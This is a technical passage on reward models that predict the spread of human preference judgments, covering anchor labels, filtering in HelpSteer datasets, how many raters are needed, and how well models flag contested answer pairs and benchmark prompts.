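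The simulation results are more encouraging. The researchers labelled each answer according to an opinion drawn at random from that answer's true distribution. The model with anchors recovered both the means and the standard deviations, while the model trained on comparisons alone did not. The anchored model kept its advantage even when the researchers corrupted up to 40 percent of the anchor labels. One label per answer was enough because each label came from a separate random draw and the network could pool the labels of similar answers.

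### Results on real preference data

For real data, the researchers trained Llama-3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on up to four datasets: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, its successor HelpSteer3, and PersonalLLM, in which ten reward models supplied the votes instead of people. They dropped every pair whose vote was evenly split, which removed many contested pairs along with the ties.

None of these datasets included the necessary anchor labels, so models generated them. The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 produced one set, and the language models DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, acting as judges, produced the other two. The table shows accuracy in percent for the 8-billion-parameter models, with the Brier score (lower is better) in brackets.

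| Training data | Model | RewardBench | PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Bradley-Terry | 72.6 (0.203) | 60.4 (0.234) |
| MultiPref | Gaussian, no anchors | 78.3 (0.178) | 60.9 (0.233) |
| MultiPref | Anchors from Skywork | 82.9 (0.151) | 61.3 (0.228) |
| MultiPref | Anchors from DeepSeek-Flash | 83.1 (0.158) | 61.0 (0.230) |
| HelpSteer2 | Bradley-Terry | 87.1 (0.130) | 60.4 (0.248) |
| HelpSteer2 | Gaussian, no anchors | 88.2 (0.119) | 60.4 (0.247) |
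| HelpSteer2 | Anchors from Skywork | 88.0 (0.129) | 61.5 (0.230) |
| HelpSteer2 | Anchors from DeepSeek-Flash | 87.6 (0.132) | 61.3 (0.229) |

Anchors helped most on RewardBench after training on MultiPref. On PPE-P, which consists of human preferences, the gains over the Gaussian model were about one percentage point or less, and they weren't uniform. For the 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref, using anchors from DeepSeek-Flash gave higher accuracy than Bradley-Terry on RewardBench (80.4 percent versus 71.7) but lower accuracy on PPE-P (58.2 percent versus 59.3).

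The method doesn't need an anchor label for every answer. On RewardBench, the 1-billion-parameter models with half the labels still beat nearly all the models without anchors. Language models trained or selected with the anchored scores also scored higher under another reward model.

Some of the improvement may be unrelated to the spread. The Skywork model that supplied the labels scores 93.1 percent on RewardBench, far above any of the models it helped train, so training on its labels also teaches a model which answers are good. A Bradley-Terry model given the same labels might have improved as much, but the experiments don't include one. The DeepSeek-Flash results on HelpSteer2 are consistent with this. That judge scores only 81.7 percent, less than the ordinary reward model trained on the same data, and its labels brought almost no gain on RewardBench.

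### Human disagreement or a judge's verdict?

Unlike the labels in the simulation, the automatic labels rest on a single score per answer. DeepSeek rated each answer from 1 to 10 on six qualities, such as factual correctness and clarity, and the researchers combined these ratings into a weighted average. They put the bars at the 25th and 75th percentiles of all the scores. They set DeepSeek's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero, so each answer got only one pair of labels. The Skywork labels also rest on a single score per answer.

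Of a hundred raters whose opinions followed A's distribution, 16 would put A below both bars, 34 between them and 50 above both. The judge always puts A in the same group. If the network learned to predict the judge perfectly, the anchor penalty would be smallest when the distribution lay entirely within that group, even if people were evenly split over the answer. Any width the anchor labels support therefore comes from the network's errors in predicting the judge, so it is closer to epistemic uncertainty than to disagreement among people.

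The human votes still affect the spread through the comparison penalty, which has ten times the weight. The model's final spread is a compromise between a width that fits the votes and a width that reflects how predictable the judge is, measured in units of the judge's score. No one has shown how much each contributes.

The paper's main evidence that anchors separate quality from uncertainty is that the predicted means and standard deviations became less correlated. But the correct correlation may not be zero, because the mean limits how large the standard deviation can be. On a scale from 0 to 4, an answer with a mean of 2 can have a standard deviation as high as 2, while one with a mean of 3.9 can't exceed about 0.62, because nearly everyone must have given it top marks. A model that removed this link would be less accurate. A direct test would compare each answer's predicted spread with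 the spread of its human ratings. HelpSteer2 makes this possible for some answers, but the paper reports no such test.

The method would work with human labels, and the paper mentions human annotators as a possible source. Different people would have to judge the same answer, or at least similar answers, and the developers would have to keep every verdict instead of the average. Even then, four raters would all pass A at the low bar about half the time, so the model would need verdicts on many similar answers to learn that some people object.

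## What labels teach a model how far judgments spread?

A reward model can learn how far judgments spread only from labels that record the spread. Most preference data contain one comparison for each pair of answers, so the model has to infer disagreement by pooling similar pairs. If raters pick the blunter answer in 60 percent of such pairs, the model can learn to predict 60 percent for the next one. But these labels don't show whether people split 60 to 40 on every pair or everyone prefers the blunter answer in 60 percent of the pairs and the gentler one in the rest.

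Other kinds of data settle more, at a higher price or with weaker ties to human opinion.

| Data | What they record | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| One comparison per pair | One person's choice | Whether other people would agree |
| Several comparisons per pair | The share who prefer each answer | Whether an even split means indifference or conflict |
| Several graded comparisons per pair | The share, and how strong each preference is | Which of the two answers people disagree about |
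| Several ratings per answer | The distribution of opinions about that answer | How opinions of two answers are related, unless the same people rate both |
| Ratings by AI models | The distribution of the models' verdicts | Whether people differ in the same way |

A model learns the most when the same people rate more than one answer. In HelpSteer2, each rater scored both answers to a prompt, one after the other. For the two political essays from earlier, such ratings would show both that readers disagree about each essay and that nearly all of them prefer the better-written one.

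### How datasets lose disagreement

Developers often collect several judgments and then discard the differences between them. Suppose 70 percent of people prefer A to B. A majority of five raters will favour A 84 percent of the time, so a Bradley-Terry model trained on the majority labels of many such pairs learns a score gap of 1.64 instead of the 0.85 that matches the 70 percent split. Developers also lose information about how strong the preferences are. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta's Llama 3 team collected four levels of preference strength, then merged the two strongest and discarded the comparisons at the two weaker ones.

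The published version of HelpSteer2 also filters out disagreement (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024). At least three raters scored each answer from 0 to 4, and two more joined if the helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. The team kept only the three scores that agreed most, and dropped the sample if even those differed by more than two points, which removed about 10 percent of the samples. All the checks together removed about half of the ratings. Clearer guidelines and the filtering raised agreement on helpfulness from 0.465 to 0.791, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

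When half of all raters give an answer a 4 and half a 0, at least three of any five raters must give the same score. If the filter looks only at these scores, it will keep three 4s or three 0s, and the recorded spread will always be zero. A network could still learn about the disagreement from similar answers, since some would be recorded as 4s and others as 0s. But the filter also makes minority judgments rarer in the data. If a fifth of raters give an answer a 0 and the rest give it a 4, only 6 percent of such answers end up with three 0s.

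HelpSteer2 filtered its ratings because careless ones make a reward model worse, but it also acknowledges that some differences between ratings come from personal preference. A model trained on its roughly 10,000 pairs scored 88.8 percent on RewardBench, while the same base model trained on the much larger HH-RLHF scored 73.9 percent. However, the two datasets differ in many ways besides filtering, and RewardBench doesn't test how well a model predicts the spread of judgments.

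*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) repeats the procedure on a larger scale, with 40,476 comparisons of general, scientific, coding and multilingual answers. Three to five human raters, who were not allowed to use language models, judged each pair on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The team again kept the three closest judgments and dropped the pair if these differed by more than two points, on the grounds that the task was "overly subjective" or that raters had missed something important. The only opposed judgments that can remain are therefore −1 and 1, which are both slight preferences.

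HelpSteer3 also shows that the strength of a stated preference depends on more than the rater's opinion. Raters from one contractor mostly chose −2 or 2, while those from another, who judged the multilingual answers, more often chose −1 or 1. The paper suggests that the contractors trained their raters differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. The mean-and-variance model of Zhang and colleagues treats "slightly better" as a fixed range of score differences. A model that does this could learn different spreads from the two groups even if their opinions were the same.

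### What raters disagree about

To study disagreement, Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual judgments behind two datasets, including those that the HelpSteer2 filter had removed. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and the unfiltered HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each. Contested pairs, where raters disagreed and at least one preference was more than slight, made up 39 percent of MultiPref and 24 percent of HelpSteer2. Strongly contested pairs made up 11 percent of MultiPref and 15 percent of HelpSteer2.

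These rates depend partly on how many people judged each pair. If 80 percent of people prefer one answer, a group of four raters will include both sides 59 percent of the time, and a group of three 48 percent of the time. The filtered HelpSteer3 judgments contain no contested pairs by this definition because the filter removes them.

Zhang and colleagues then read contested pairs to find out why raters had disagreed. They developed ten categories of causes using 100 pairs from each dataset. Three of the researchers then labelled another 50 pairs from each dataset to check whether they could apply the categories consistently, and their agreement was moderate. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a pair can have several causes.

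| Cause | Example or meaning | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | "Pretend you are a postgresql server" | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How technical an explanation should be | 10% | 10% |
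| Safety | Whether or how to refuse a risky request | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether the model should say it can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | One answer helps and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | A gentle refusal or a blunt one | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False claims or broken output | 14% | 24% |

With samples this small, any of the larger percentages could easily be off by ten points, but the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets is still clearly how long an answer should be. Much of the spread that a model learns from these data will therefore concern style rather than deep conflicts of values.

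The zeros for safety in HelpSteer2 reflect its choice of prompts more than agreement about refusals. MultiPref includes prompts written to provoke harmful answers, while HelpSteer2 consists mostly of everyday requests that ChatGPT users shared. HelpSteer2's raters also had instructions to flag unsafe content. A model trained only on HelpSteer2 would have little chance to learn that people disagree about refusals.

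### When the disagreement comes from a mistake

Errors were a cause of disagreement in 14 percent of the contested MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of those in HelpSteer2, or about 6 percent of all pairs in each dataset. Zhang and colleagues note that mistakes can be hard to detect and that raters may differ over how much they matter. If 30 percent of raters notice a false claim and give the answer a 0, while the others miss it and give a 4, the ratings have the same two peaks as they would if the raters had split over taste.

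How a reward model should treat this spread depends on its use. If developers want to steer a language model away from answers that some people judge very bad, the reward model should keep the low peak, because the 30 percent are right. A lower quantile is closer than the mean of 2.8 to the rating everyone would give after checking the facts. But if developers want to know which answers appeal to different groups, the spread caused by errors doesn't help, because nobody wants an answer with the false claim in it.

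A rater who misreads a good answer and gives it a 0 also adds to the spread, but the model should ignore that score. Developers can't tell a careful minority from a careless one by the scores alone. Written reasons would help, and HelpSteer3's raters had to justify each choice in a sentence or two. Developers could also show the disputed claim to the other raters and ask them to rate the answer again. Disagreements about taste should remain after this, while those caused by an overlooked error should mostly disappear.

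### What a handful of raters can show

Even perfectly careful raters give only a rough picture of an answer when there are few of them. If people split 70 to 30 on a pair, four raters will still all choose the same side with a probability of

$$0.7^4 + 0.3^4 \approx 0.25$$

Estimates of the variance are also very noisy. If opinions follow a normal distribution, the variance calculated from $n$ ratings has a typical relative error of

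$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n-1}}$$

which is 71 percent for five raters. The last column of the table shows how often a group of raters would include nobody from a tenth of the population that hates the answer.

| Raters | A 70/30 split looks unanimous | Relative error of the variance | A 10 percent minority is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 100% | 73% |
| 4 | 25% | 82% | 66% |
| 5 | 17% | 71% | 59% |
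| 10 | 3% | 47% | 35% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 32% | 12% |
| 50 | 0% | 20% | 0.5% |

Even a few ratings are usually enough to detect a large difference in spread. In the running example, the standard deviations for A and B are 1.0 and 0.2. If five raters score both on a fine scale, and their opinions of the two are independent, A's ratings will have the larger variance 99.6 percent of the time. If B's standard deviation were 0.7, B's ratings would have the larger variance a quarter of the time.

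The relative error in the estimated variance also depends on the shape of the distribution. With five raters, it is 32 percent if people split evenly between 0 and 4, because both scores nearly always appear in the sample. If a tenth of people give a 0 and the rest a 4, it is 123 percent. The labels are therefore less reliable for answers that a small minority hates, which are the ones a lower quantile is supposed to catch.

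### More raters or more answers?

With a fixed budget, each extra rating of one answer means one fewer rating of another, but at least two ratings of the same answer are needed to separate disagreement about an answer from differences between answers. Half the squared difference between two ratings is an unbiased estimate of the variance. For the divisive answer, this estimate is 8 when the two raters disagree and 0 when they agree, which averages to the correct value of 4.

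The best number of ratings per answer depends on whether the labels are for training or testing. Suppose developers can afford 1,000 ratings of answers that all have the same spread, with normally distributed opinions. Two ratings each of 500 answers would give the variance to within about 6.3 percent, five ratings each of 200 answers to within 5 percent, and 100 ratings each of ten answers to within 4.5 percent. Collecting more than about five ratings per answer hardly improves the estimate and leaves the network far fewer answers to learn from. Testing whether the model is right about one particular answer, however, requires measuring that answer's own spread.

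*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (Wen, Zhang and Tan, 2026) predicted how one person would label the emotion in a line of dialogue, using other people's labels of the same line. In each of three datasets, adding a second person's label improved the prediction only about a third as much as adding the first. More labels can still help identify the items people disagree about. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) used 3,113 pairs of sentences for which 100 people had each judged whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli trained networks on the labels of 3 to 100 of these people per pair. Labels from ten people were enough for 87 to 95 percent of the possible improvement in matching the distribution of labels, but learning which pairs people disagreed about most required labels from 20 to 50.

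On that second task, networks trained on all 100 labels had a correlation of 0.64 between predicted and actual disagreement, compared with 0.49 for networks trained on majority labels. Label smoothing, which adds the same amount of doubt to every majority label, did not raise the correlation above 0.49. However, Kohli kept the number of pairs fixed, so the experiment doesn't show that having 20 raters judge each pair is better than having one rater judge each of 20 times as many pairs.

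For testing, direct evidence supports using more raters per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, when comparing two AI models on a fixed budget, as many as 100 ratings of each item can give more reproducible results than fewer ratings of more items. The number needed rises when the analysis accounts for each rater judging many items with consistent habits. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), this raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 for one measure on a dataset of safety judgments.

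### Asking one rater about everyone

Another way to save money is to ask each rater for more information. Liu and colleagues propose telling raters that "slightly better" means that 75 percent of the population would prefer the answer. That choice then becomes a soft label of 0.75, while "same" becomes 0.5 and "better" becomes 1. They assume that raters' labels average out to the true share of people who prefer the answer. For example, if the true share is 0.8 and the only options are 0, 0.5 and 1, the labels average out correctly when 60 percent of raters say "better" and 40 percent say "same".

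Under this assumption, finer labels have the same average penalty as simple votes but less random variation. Liu and colleagues prove that this lowers a standard measure of how easily a model can fit noise. In their experiment, a small Llama model scored 76.7 percent on RewardBench when trained on simple votes, 80.2 percent with three levels, 81.0 with five levels, and 81.9 with the exact shares. But the labels came from another reward model whose scores defined the true shares, so the assumption held by design and the experiment doesn't test whether people can estimate what others prefer.

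The method also gives little information about the spread. When the divisive answer competes with the dull one, half of raters would normally say that the first is much better and half that it is much worse. Under the new instruction, a rater who knows that people are split should answer "same", and so should everyone else. The soft label of 0.5 is correct, but the raters' labels no longer differ, so they would look the same as the labels for two answers that differ only in a comma. If everyone slightly prefers the same answer, the right label under this instruction is "better", because the whole population would choose it.

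### AI models as raters

AI models can produce any number of ratings cheaply, but they make similar errors, so additional models add little new information. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) had 32 models label sentence pairs from the collection that Kohli used, along with a third set of language tasks. Together, the models matched the human distribution as well as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 randomly chosen people would on the three sets. Adding any number of similar models would raise these figures only to about 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7, because averaging can't remove an error that the models share.

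Disagreement between models still gives some indication of where people disagree. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models disagree with one another much more on texts that also divide human raters. Developers could use this disagreement to choose which texts to send to human raters, even if it can't replace those raters.

*PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024) uses reward models in place of people. It collected eight answers to each of 10,402 prompts and scored them with ten reward models. Each simulated user's score for an answer is a weighted average of the ten models' scores, with random weights. The most popular answer won a majority of the simulated users for only about half the prompts. When the researchers instead asked one reward model to judge as people with different backgrounds would, the most popular answer won a majority for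 close to 90 percent of the prompts.

PersonalLLM is useful for testing methods because every simulated user can score every answer, so the true spread is known exactly, without sampling error. But the spread depends on which ten reward models were combined and how the weights were drawn, and Zollo and colleagues do not claim that their simulated users closely resemble real people.

### Predicting the spread of graded ratings

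Developers who have human ratings can train a model to predict either the variance of the ratings or their whole distribution. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) compared the two approaches on three datasets. The first has 35,800 texts rated for offensiveness by about four people each, the second has 5,990 texts rated for hatefulness by about eleven, and the third has 106,000 comments rated for toxicity by about five. The first two use a three-point scale and the third a five-point scale. A fixed language model turned each text into a list of numbers, and a small network made predictions from those numbers.

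The table gives the squared error of the predicted variance (lower is better) and, in brackets, its rank correlation with the observed variance (higher is better). The transport loss and the KL divergence are those described earlier. The cumulative loss treats each step on the scale as a separate yes-or-no question, and the binary baseline is trained only to predict whether ratings fall in the upper part of the scale.

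| Training target | Offensiveness | Hatefulness | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.195 (0.389) | 0.197 (0.424) | 1.005 (0.308) |
| Distribution, transport loss | 0.227 (0.393) | 0.216 (0.454) | 1.179 (0.307) |
| Distribution, transport loss plus error in the mean | 0.206 (0.386) | 0.197 (0.445) | 1.087 (0.303) |
| Distribution, cumulative loss | 0.248 (0.371) | 0.204 (0.449) | 1.056 (0.306) |
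| Distribution, KL divergence | 0.251 (0.372) | 0.206 (0.445) | 1.061 (0.298) |
| Binary baseline | 0.218 (0.344) | 0.275 (0.435) | 2.203 (0.290) |

Predicting the variance directly gave the lowest squared error, or tied for it, on all three datasets. Predicting the distribution ranked the texts better on hatefulness, whichever loss the network used, but the best results on the other two datasets were nearly equal. Zhang and Çöltekin suggest that a network trained on the variance fits the noise in it, while one trained on the full distribution learns more stable patterns. But the advantage was largest on the dataset with the most ratings per text, where the labels should be least noisy, so noise is probably not the whole reason. The hatefulness dataset is also by far the smallest, which makes overfitting more likely.

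The larger squared errors may have a different cause. Suppose the network can't distinguish two equally large groups of comments, and raters unanimously give one group a 0 and the other a 4. The best prediction of the distribution is then half 0s and half 4s, which has a variance of 4, even though raters agreed on every comment. A network trained on the variance would correctly predict zero. The results are consistent with this explanation, since the distribution models in particular rarely predicted a variance near zero for texts that raters agreed on.

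A distribution contains information that its variance lacks. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) gives the example of a text that 20 percent of people would label positive, while the model predicts 80 percent. The variance is 0.16 in both cases, so the model gets the variance exactly right but the majority label wrong.

All the models pushed their predictions toward the middle. They ranked groups of texts in roughly the right order, but predicted too much variance where raters agreed and too little where they disagreed most. The same happened with opposing camps, which Zhang and Çöltekin measure with an opposition index:

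$$2 \cdot \min(P_{\text{low}}, P_{\text{high}}) \cdot (1 - P_{\text{mid}})$$

The three probabilities are the shares of low, high and middle ratings. The index is 1 for the divisive answer and 0 for the dull one. For texts with an observed index near 1, the models predicted only about 0.4, which is the index for an 80-to-20 split.

Some of this compression is correct. If people split 80 to 20 on a text, four raters will divide evenly 15 percent of the time, so many texts with an observed index of 1 are less divisive than they look. The rest of the compression comes from influences on judgment that can't be inferred from the text, such as the raters' politics or experience. In a cautious reward model, compression weakens the effect of the spread. If the predicted standard deviations in the running example were 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B, instead of 1.0 and 0.2, B's lead at the 0.01-quantile would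 shrink from 1.36 to 0.43.

### Whose judgments?

A predicted spread describes the judgments of the people who supplied the labels. MultiPref's labels come from 189 English speakers recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies. HelpSteer2 used about 1,000 people in the United States, hired through the data company Scale AI. HelpSteer3 drew on more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions, but many were specialists, since raters needed a relevant degree for scientific questions and work experience for coding questions.

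More judgments from the same people don't make a small pool more representative. Suppose a tenth of the public holds some view, and a dataset uses judgments from 189 people chosen at random. The share of them who hold that view could easily be from 6 to 14 percent, and it stays the same whether they judge 1,000 pairs or a million. Paid raters also aren't a random sample of the public.

Quality control can narrow the pool of raters further. HelpSteer2's contractor removed ratings from people who consistently disagreed with the others. This filters out careless raters, but it can also remove people who consistently hold an unusual view. In the college-admissions example, if none of the raters needs help paying for college, they may all find the Pell Grant information a little tedious. The model would then learn a narrow distribution for an answer that matters a great deal to a fifth of its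 users.

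## How well do predicted spreads find contested answers and competing objectives?

Predicted spreads can help reveal that a dataset mixes two objectives, but they are much worse at identifying which answers people disagree about. The best models in published tests rank a contested pair above an uncontested one about 60 to 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

### One number for a whole dataset

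Siththaranjan and colleagues measure the effect of hidden context on a whole dataset with $r^2$, a statistic borrowed from regression:

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)] + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2(a)]}$$

Here $\mu(a)$ and $\sigma^2(a)$ are the mean and variance the model predicts for answer $a$. The numerator measures how much the means vary across answers. The denominator is the numerator plus the average variance within each answer's distribution. An $r^2$ of 1 means the text accounts for all the variation in judgments, and $1-r^2$ is the predicted share due to hidden context.

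Across answers A and B and the five mediocre answers from earlier, the variance of the seven means is 0.133 and the average variance within an answer is 0.177, so $r^2$ is 0.43. If A, the only contested answer, had a standard deviation of 0.2 like the others, $r^2$ would be 0.77.

For a test on real text, the researchers used the helpfulness and harmlessness halves of HH-RLHF. The harmlessness prompts were mostly written to provoke bad behaviour, while the helpfulness prompts were mostly ordinary requests, so models trained on both could infer the objective from the prompt. To hide the objective better, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite objective. When GPT-3.5 applied the same objective as the original rater, it agreed with that rater 63 percent of the time, similar to how often the dataset's creators had agreed with their raters.

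| Training labels | $r^2$, mean-and-variance model | $r^2$, categorical model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both kinds of model had their lowest $r^2$ on the combined labels, although they received no indication that there were two objectives. But the relabelling made this an unusually clear case. In the original dataset, the prompt revealed the objective, so the drop in $r^2$ would probably have been smaller and the conflict less important.

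### What a low value leaves open

A simple calculation shows what the drop depends on. Suppose half the judgments follow helpfulness and half follow harmlessness, and everyone applying the same objective agrees. Suppose also that the two scores have the same average and variance across answers, with a correlation of $\rho$ between them. An answer's mean is then halfway between its two scores, and its standard deviation is half the distance between them. This gives

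$$r^2 = \frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

Two objectives that always agree give an $r^2$ of 1, so the measure cannot be used to distinguish them from a single objective. Unrelated objectives give 0.5, and directly opposed ones give 0. The measure reflects how much objectives conflict, but a single objective on which people disagree can produce the same value as two conflicting ones. A developer who finds an $r^2$ of 0.5 doesn't know which answers are affected, or whether the cause is two sets of instructions, two groups of raters or many careless ratings.

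There is also no fixed threshold at which $r^2$ becomes worrying. The categorical model's $r^2$ for harmlessness alone is 0.53, the same as the mean-and-variance model's for both objectives together. Part of the difference between the models may come from a term rewarding spread-out distributions, which Siththaranjan and colleagues added to the categorical model's training to keep it stable.

The value of $r^2$ also depends on the answers in the dataset. If they are all of similar quality, the means vary little and $r^2$ is low even when raters mostly agree. For A and B alone, it is only 0.11. Comparisons don't determine the scale, but this doesn't affect $r^2$, because doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves it unchanged. They also don't determine how the means for one prompt relate to the means for another, and this does affect the numerator. It is safest to use $r^2$ as the experiment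 does, to compare the same kind of model on different parts of the same data.

### Ranking pairs by how contested they are

Developers need the spread of each answer to find individual conflicts. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a user asks for a Wikipedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. Their mean-and-variance model gave the compliant answer a higher mean than the refusal but also a wider distribution, as expected if the two objectives conflict.

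Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of detection on hundreds of pairs and measured it by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of contested pairs a detector catches against the share of agreed pairs it wrongly flags, as its threshold varies. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen contested pair gets a higher detection score than a randomly chosen agreed pair. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and a random one has an AUROC of 0.5.

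Each type of model needs its own detection rule. For models with a single score, a pair counts as more contested the smaller the gap between its two scores. For a mean-and-variance model, the rule subtracts the spreads from the gap between the means:

$$|\mu_A - \mu_B| - \lambda(\sigma_A + \sigma_B)$$

A lower result means a more contested pair. With $\lambda = 1$, the running example gets 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7, while a pair with the same means and standard deviations of 0.2 each gets 0.1. Zhang and colleagues chose $\lambda$ using 500 separate pairs. For the rating classifier, they used the product of the probabilities of a 1 and a 5, as described earlier.

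| Model | AUROC, MultiPref | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward (27 billion parameters), single score | 0.494 | – |
| Nemotron (70 billion parameters), single score | 0.400 | – |
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Regression, combined ratings | – | 0.488 |
| Regression, all ratings | – | 0.481 |
| Mean-and-variance, Gaussian loss | 0.549 | 0.573 |
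| Mean-and-variance, graded labels | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Rating classifier | – | 0.648 |

Every distributional model did better than chance and every single-score model did worse. Size didn't help, since the largest model had the lowest AUROC.

However, Nemotron's below-chance AUROC on MultiPref rises to 0.600 if we flag the pairs with the largest score gaps instead of the smallest. That is close to the 0.615 of the best mean-and-variance model. The same reversal would give the Bradley-Terry model trained on all labels 0.562, more than the original Gaussian loss achieved. This fits the earlier finding that strongly contested pairs had larger gaps than agreed ones. Perhaps answers that provoke strong feelings on both sides tend to differ greatly, as when one complies and the other refuses. Choosing the direction after seeing the results is a little unfair, but the distributional models also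 had a parameter fitted to separate data. On HelpSteer2, reversing the rule gives the single-score models at most 0.519, so the distributions clearly help there.

The test sets also have only about 55 to 75 strongly contested pairs each, so chance alone could move any of these figures by about 0.08. The classifier's lead over the mean-and-variance model on HelpSteer2 is within that range. Having few raters per pair lowers the results too. They sometimes agree on a contested pair by chance, and a model that correctly predicts disagreement is then marked wrong.

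### Flagging 1,000 pairs

Suppose a developer has 1,000 new pairs, can't afford to have several people judge each one, and wants to use a model to find the strongly contested ones. There would be about 150 of these if the pairs resemble HelpSteer2, and about 110 if they resemble MultiPref.

Zhang and colleagues report only the area under each ROC curve (AUROC), not the curve itself, so we have to assume its shape. For the table, we assume that detection scores follow two normal distributions with the same standard deviation, one for strongly contested pairs and one for all other pairs, spaced to give the reported AUROC.

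| Pairs flagged | Found by the classifier (of 150) | Found by chance | Found by the mean-and-variance model (of 110) | Found by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 15 | 20 | 11 |
| 250 | 61 | 38 | 42 | 28 |
| 500 | 101 | 75 | 71 | 55 |
| 800 | 136 | 120 | 98 | 88 |

A developer who reads the 100 most suspicious pairs would find nearly twice as many strong conflicts as in a random sample of the same size. This is useful for learning what kinds of conflict the data contain, but much less useful for cleaning a dataset. To find nine tenths of the conflicts, the developer would have to flag about 800 of the 1,000 pairs. Removing the top 100 would leave at least four fifths of the conflicts and discard 70 or 80 pairs without a strong conflict.

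These numbers are probably optimistic because they are based on the assumption that raters agreed on all the remaining pairs. Many of those pairs are mildly contested and would be harder to tell apart from the strongly contested ones.

### Contested prompts in a benchmark

Zhang and colleagues read the top of the list when they applied their classifier to WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model grades other models' answers to real users' requests. They were concerned that such a judge picks winners where people disagree. MultiPref has contested pairs in which one answer complies with a prompt designed to elicit harmful content and the other refuses. On these pairs, an AI judge chose the complying answer 68 percent of the time and the refusal 18 percent. A company that decides to refuse such requests would lose points for a policy that many raters support.

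For each WildBench prompt, the researchers averaged the classifier's detection scores for the answers of the five highest-ranked models. They read the 50 prompts with the highest averages (the top 5 percent). In 21 of them (42 percent), the models differed over whether to comply or refuse. Another 8 (16 percent) were underspecified, so a model could reasonably either answer or ask what the user meant.

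The top three prompts suggest what the classifier detects. One user asked for a description of a person in a linked photo, including their estimated height. Another asked for a violent and suggestive scene with characters from the video game *Resident Evil*. WildBench's judge gave 8 out of 10 to a model that wrote the scene and 4 to one that declined. The third prompt linked to a picture of an integral. A model that began solving it as if it could see the picture got 8, and one that said it couldn't view images got 3. The least contested prompts included questions about walkable cities and careers in mining engineering.

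In the comply-or-refuse cases, WildBench's judge preferred the complying answer every time. In six of the underspecified cases, a model had asked for clarification, and the response asking for it lost in five.

This shows how a weak detector can still be useful, since 50 prompts are few enough to read. But Zhang and colleagues didn't read 50 random prompts for comparison, so we can't tell how much the ranking raised the share of refusals. They also didn't ask several people to judge the flagged answers. At least 21 of the 50 prompts fit neither category, and some of those may be false alarms.

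They recommend that benchmark authors examine such prompts and remove the divisive ones from tests of general ability. Removing them all would also discard many cases that show how a model handles risky requests, so it would make sense to test those separately.

### Samples compared with human ratings

A model that correctly ranks answers by how contested they are may still get the shape of the distribution wrong. Wang and colleagues checked the shape by measuring three distances between their diffusion model's samples and the repeated ratings in HelpSteer2. The first is the Wasserstein distance, the transport measure described earlier. The other two compare the distributions rating by rating and ignore how far apart the ratings are. They are the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence, and the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities.

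The main baseline is a global prior, which predicts the dataset's overall rating distribution for every answer. A second baseline uses one normal distribution for every answer. Lower distances are better.

| Prediction | Attribute | Wasserstein | Jensen-Shannon | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion samples | Helpfulness | 0.804 | 0.215 | 0.907 |
| Global prior | Helpfulness | 1.030 | 0.231 | 1.012 |
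| Same normal distribution | Helpfulness | 1.032 | 0.254 | 1.054 |
| Diffusion samples | Correctness | 0.846 | 0.251 | 1.006 |
| Global prior | Correctness | 1.019 | 0.224 | 0.994 |
| Same normal distribution | Correctness | 1.024 | 0.252 | 1.052 |

On helpfulness, the diffusion model did best on all three distances. On correctness, it did best only on the Wasserstein distance, and the prior, which ignores the answer, did better on the other two. This may be because the model predicts roughly where the ratings lie but not the exact shape of their distribution. If everyone gives an answer a 4 and a model predicts a 3, the Wasserstein distance is only 1 on this five-point scale, while the L1 distance is 2, its maximum.

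None of these distances can reach zero in practice, because three to five ratings are a rough sample. If half of people would rate an answer 0 and the other half 4, even a perfect prediction would have an average L1 distance of 0.375 from the ratings of four people.

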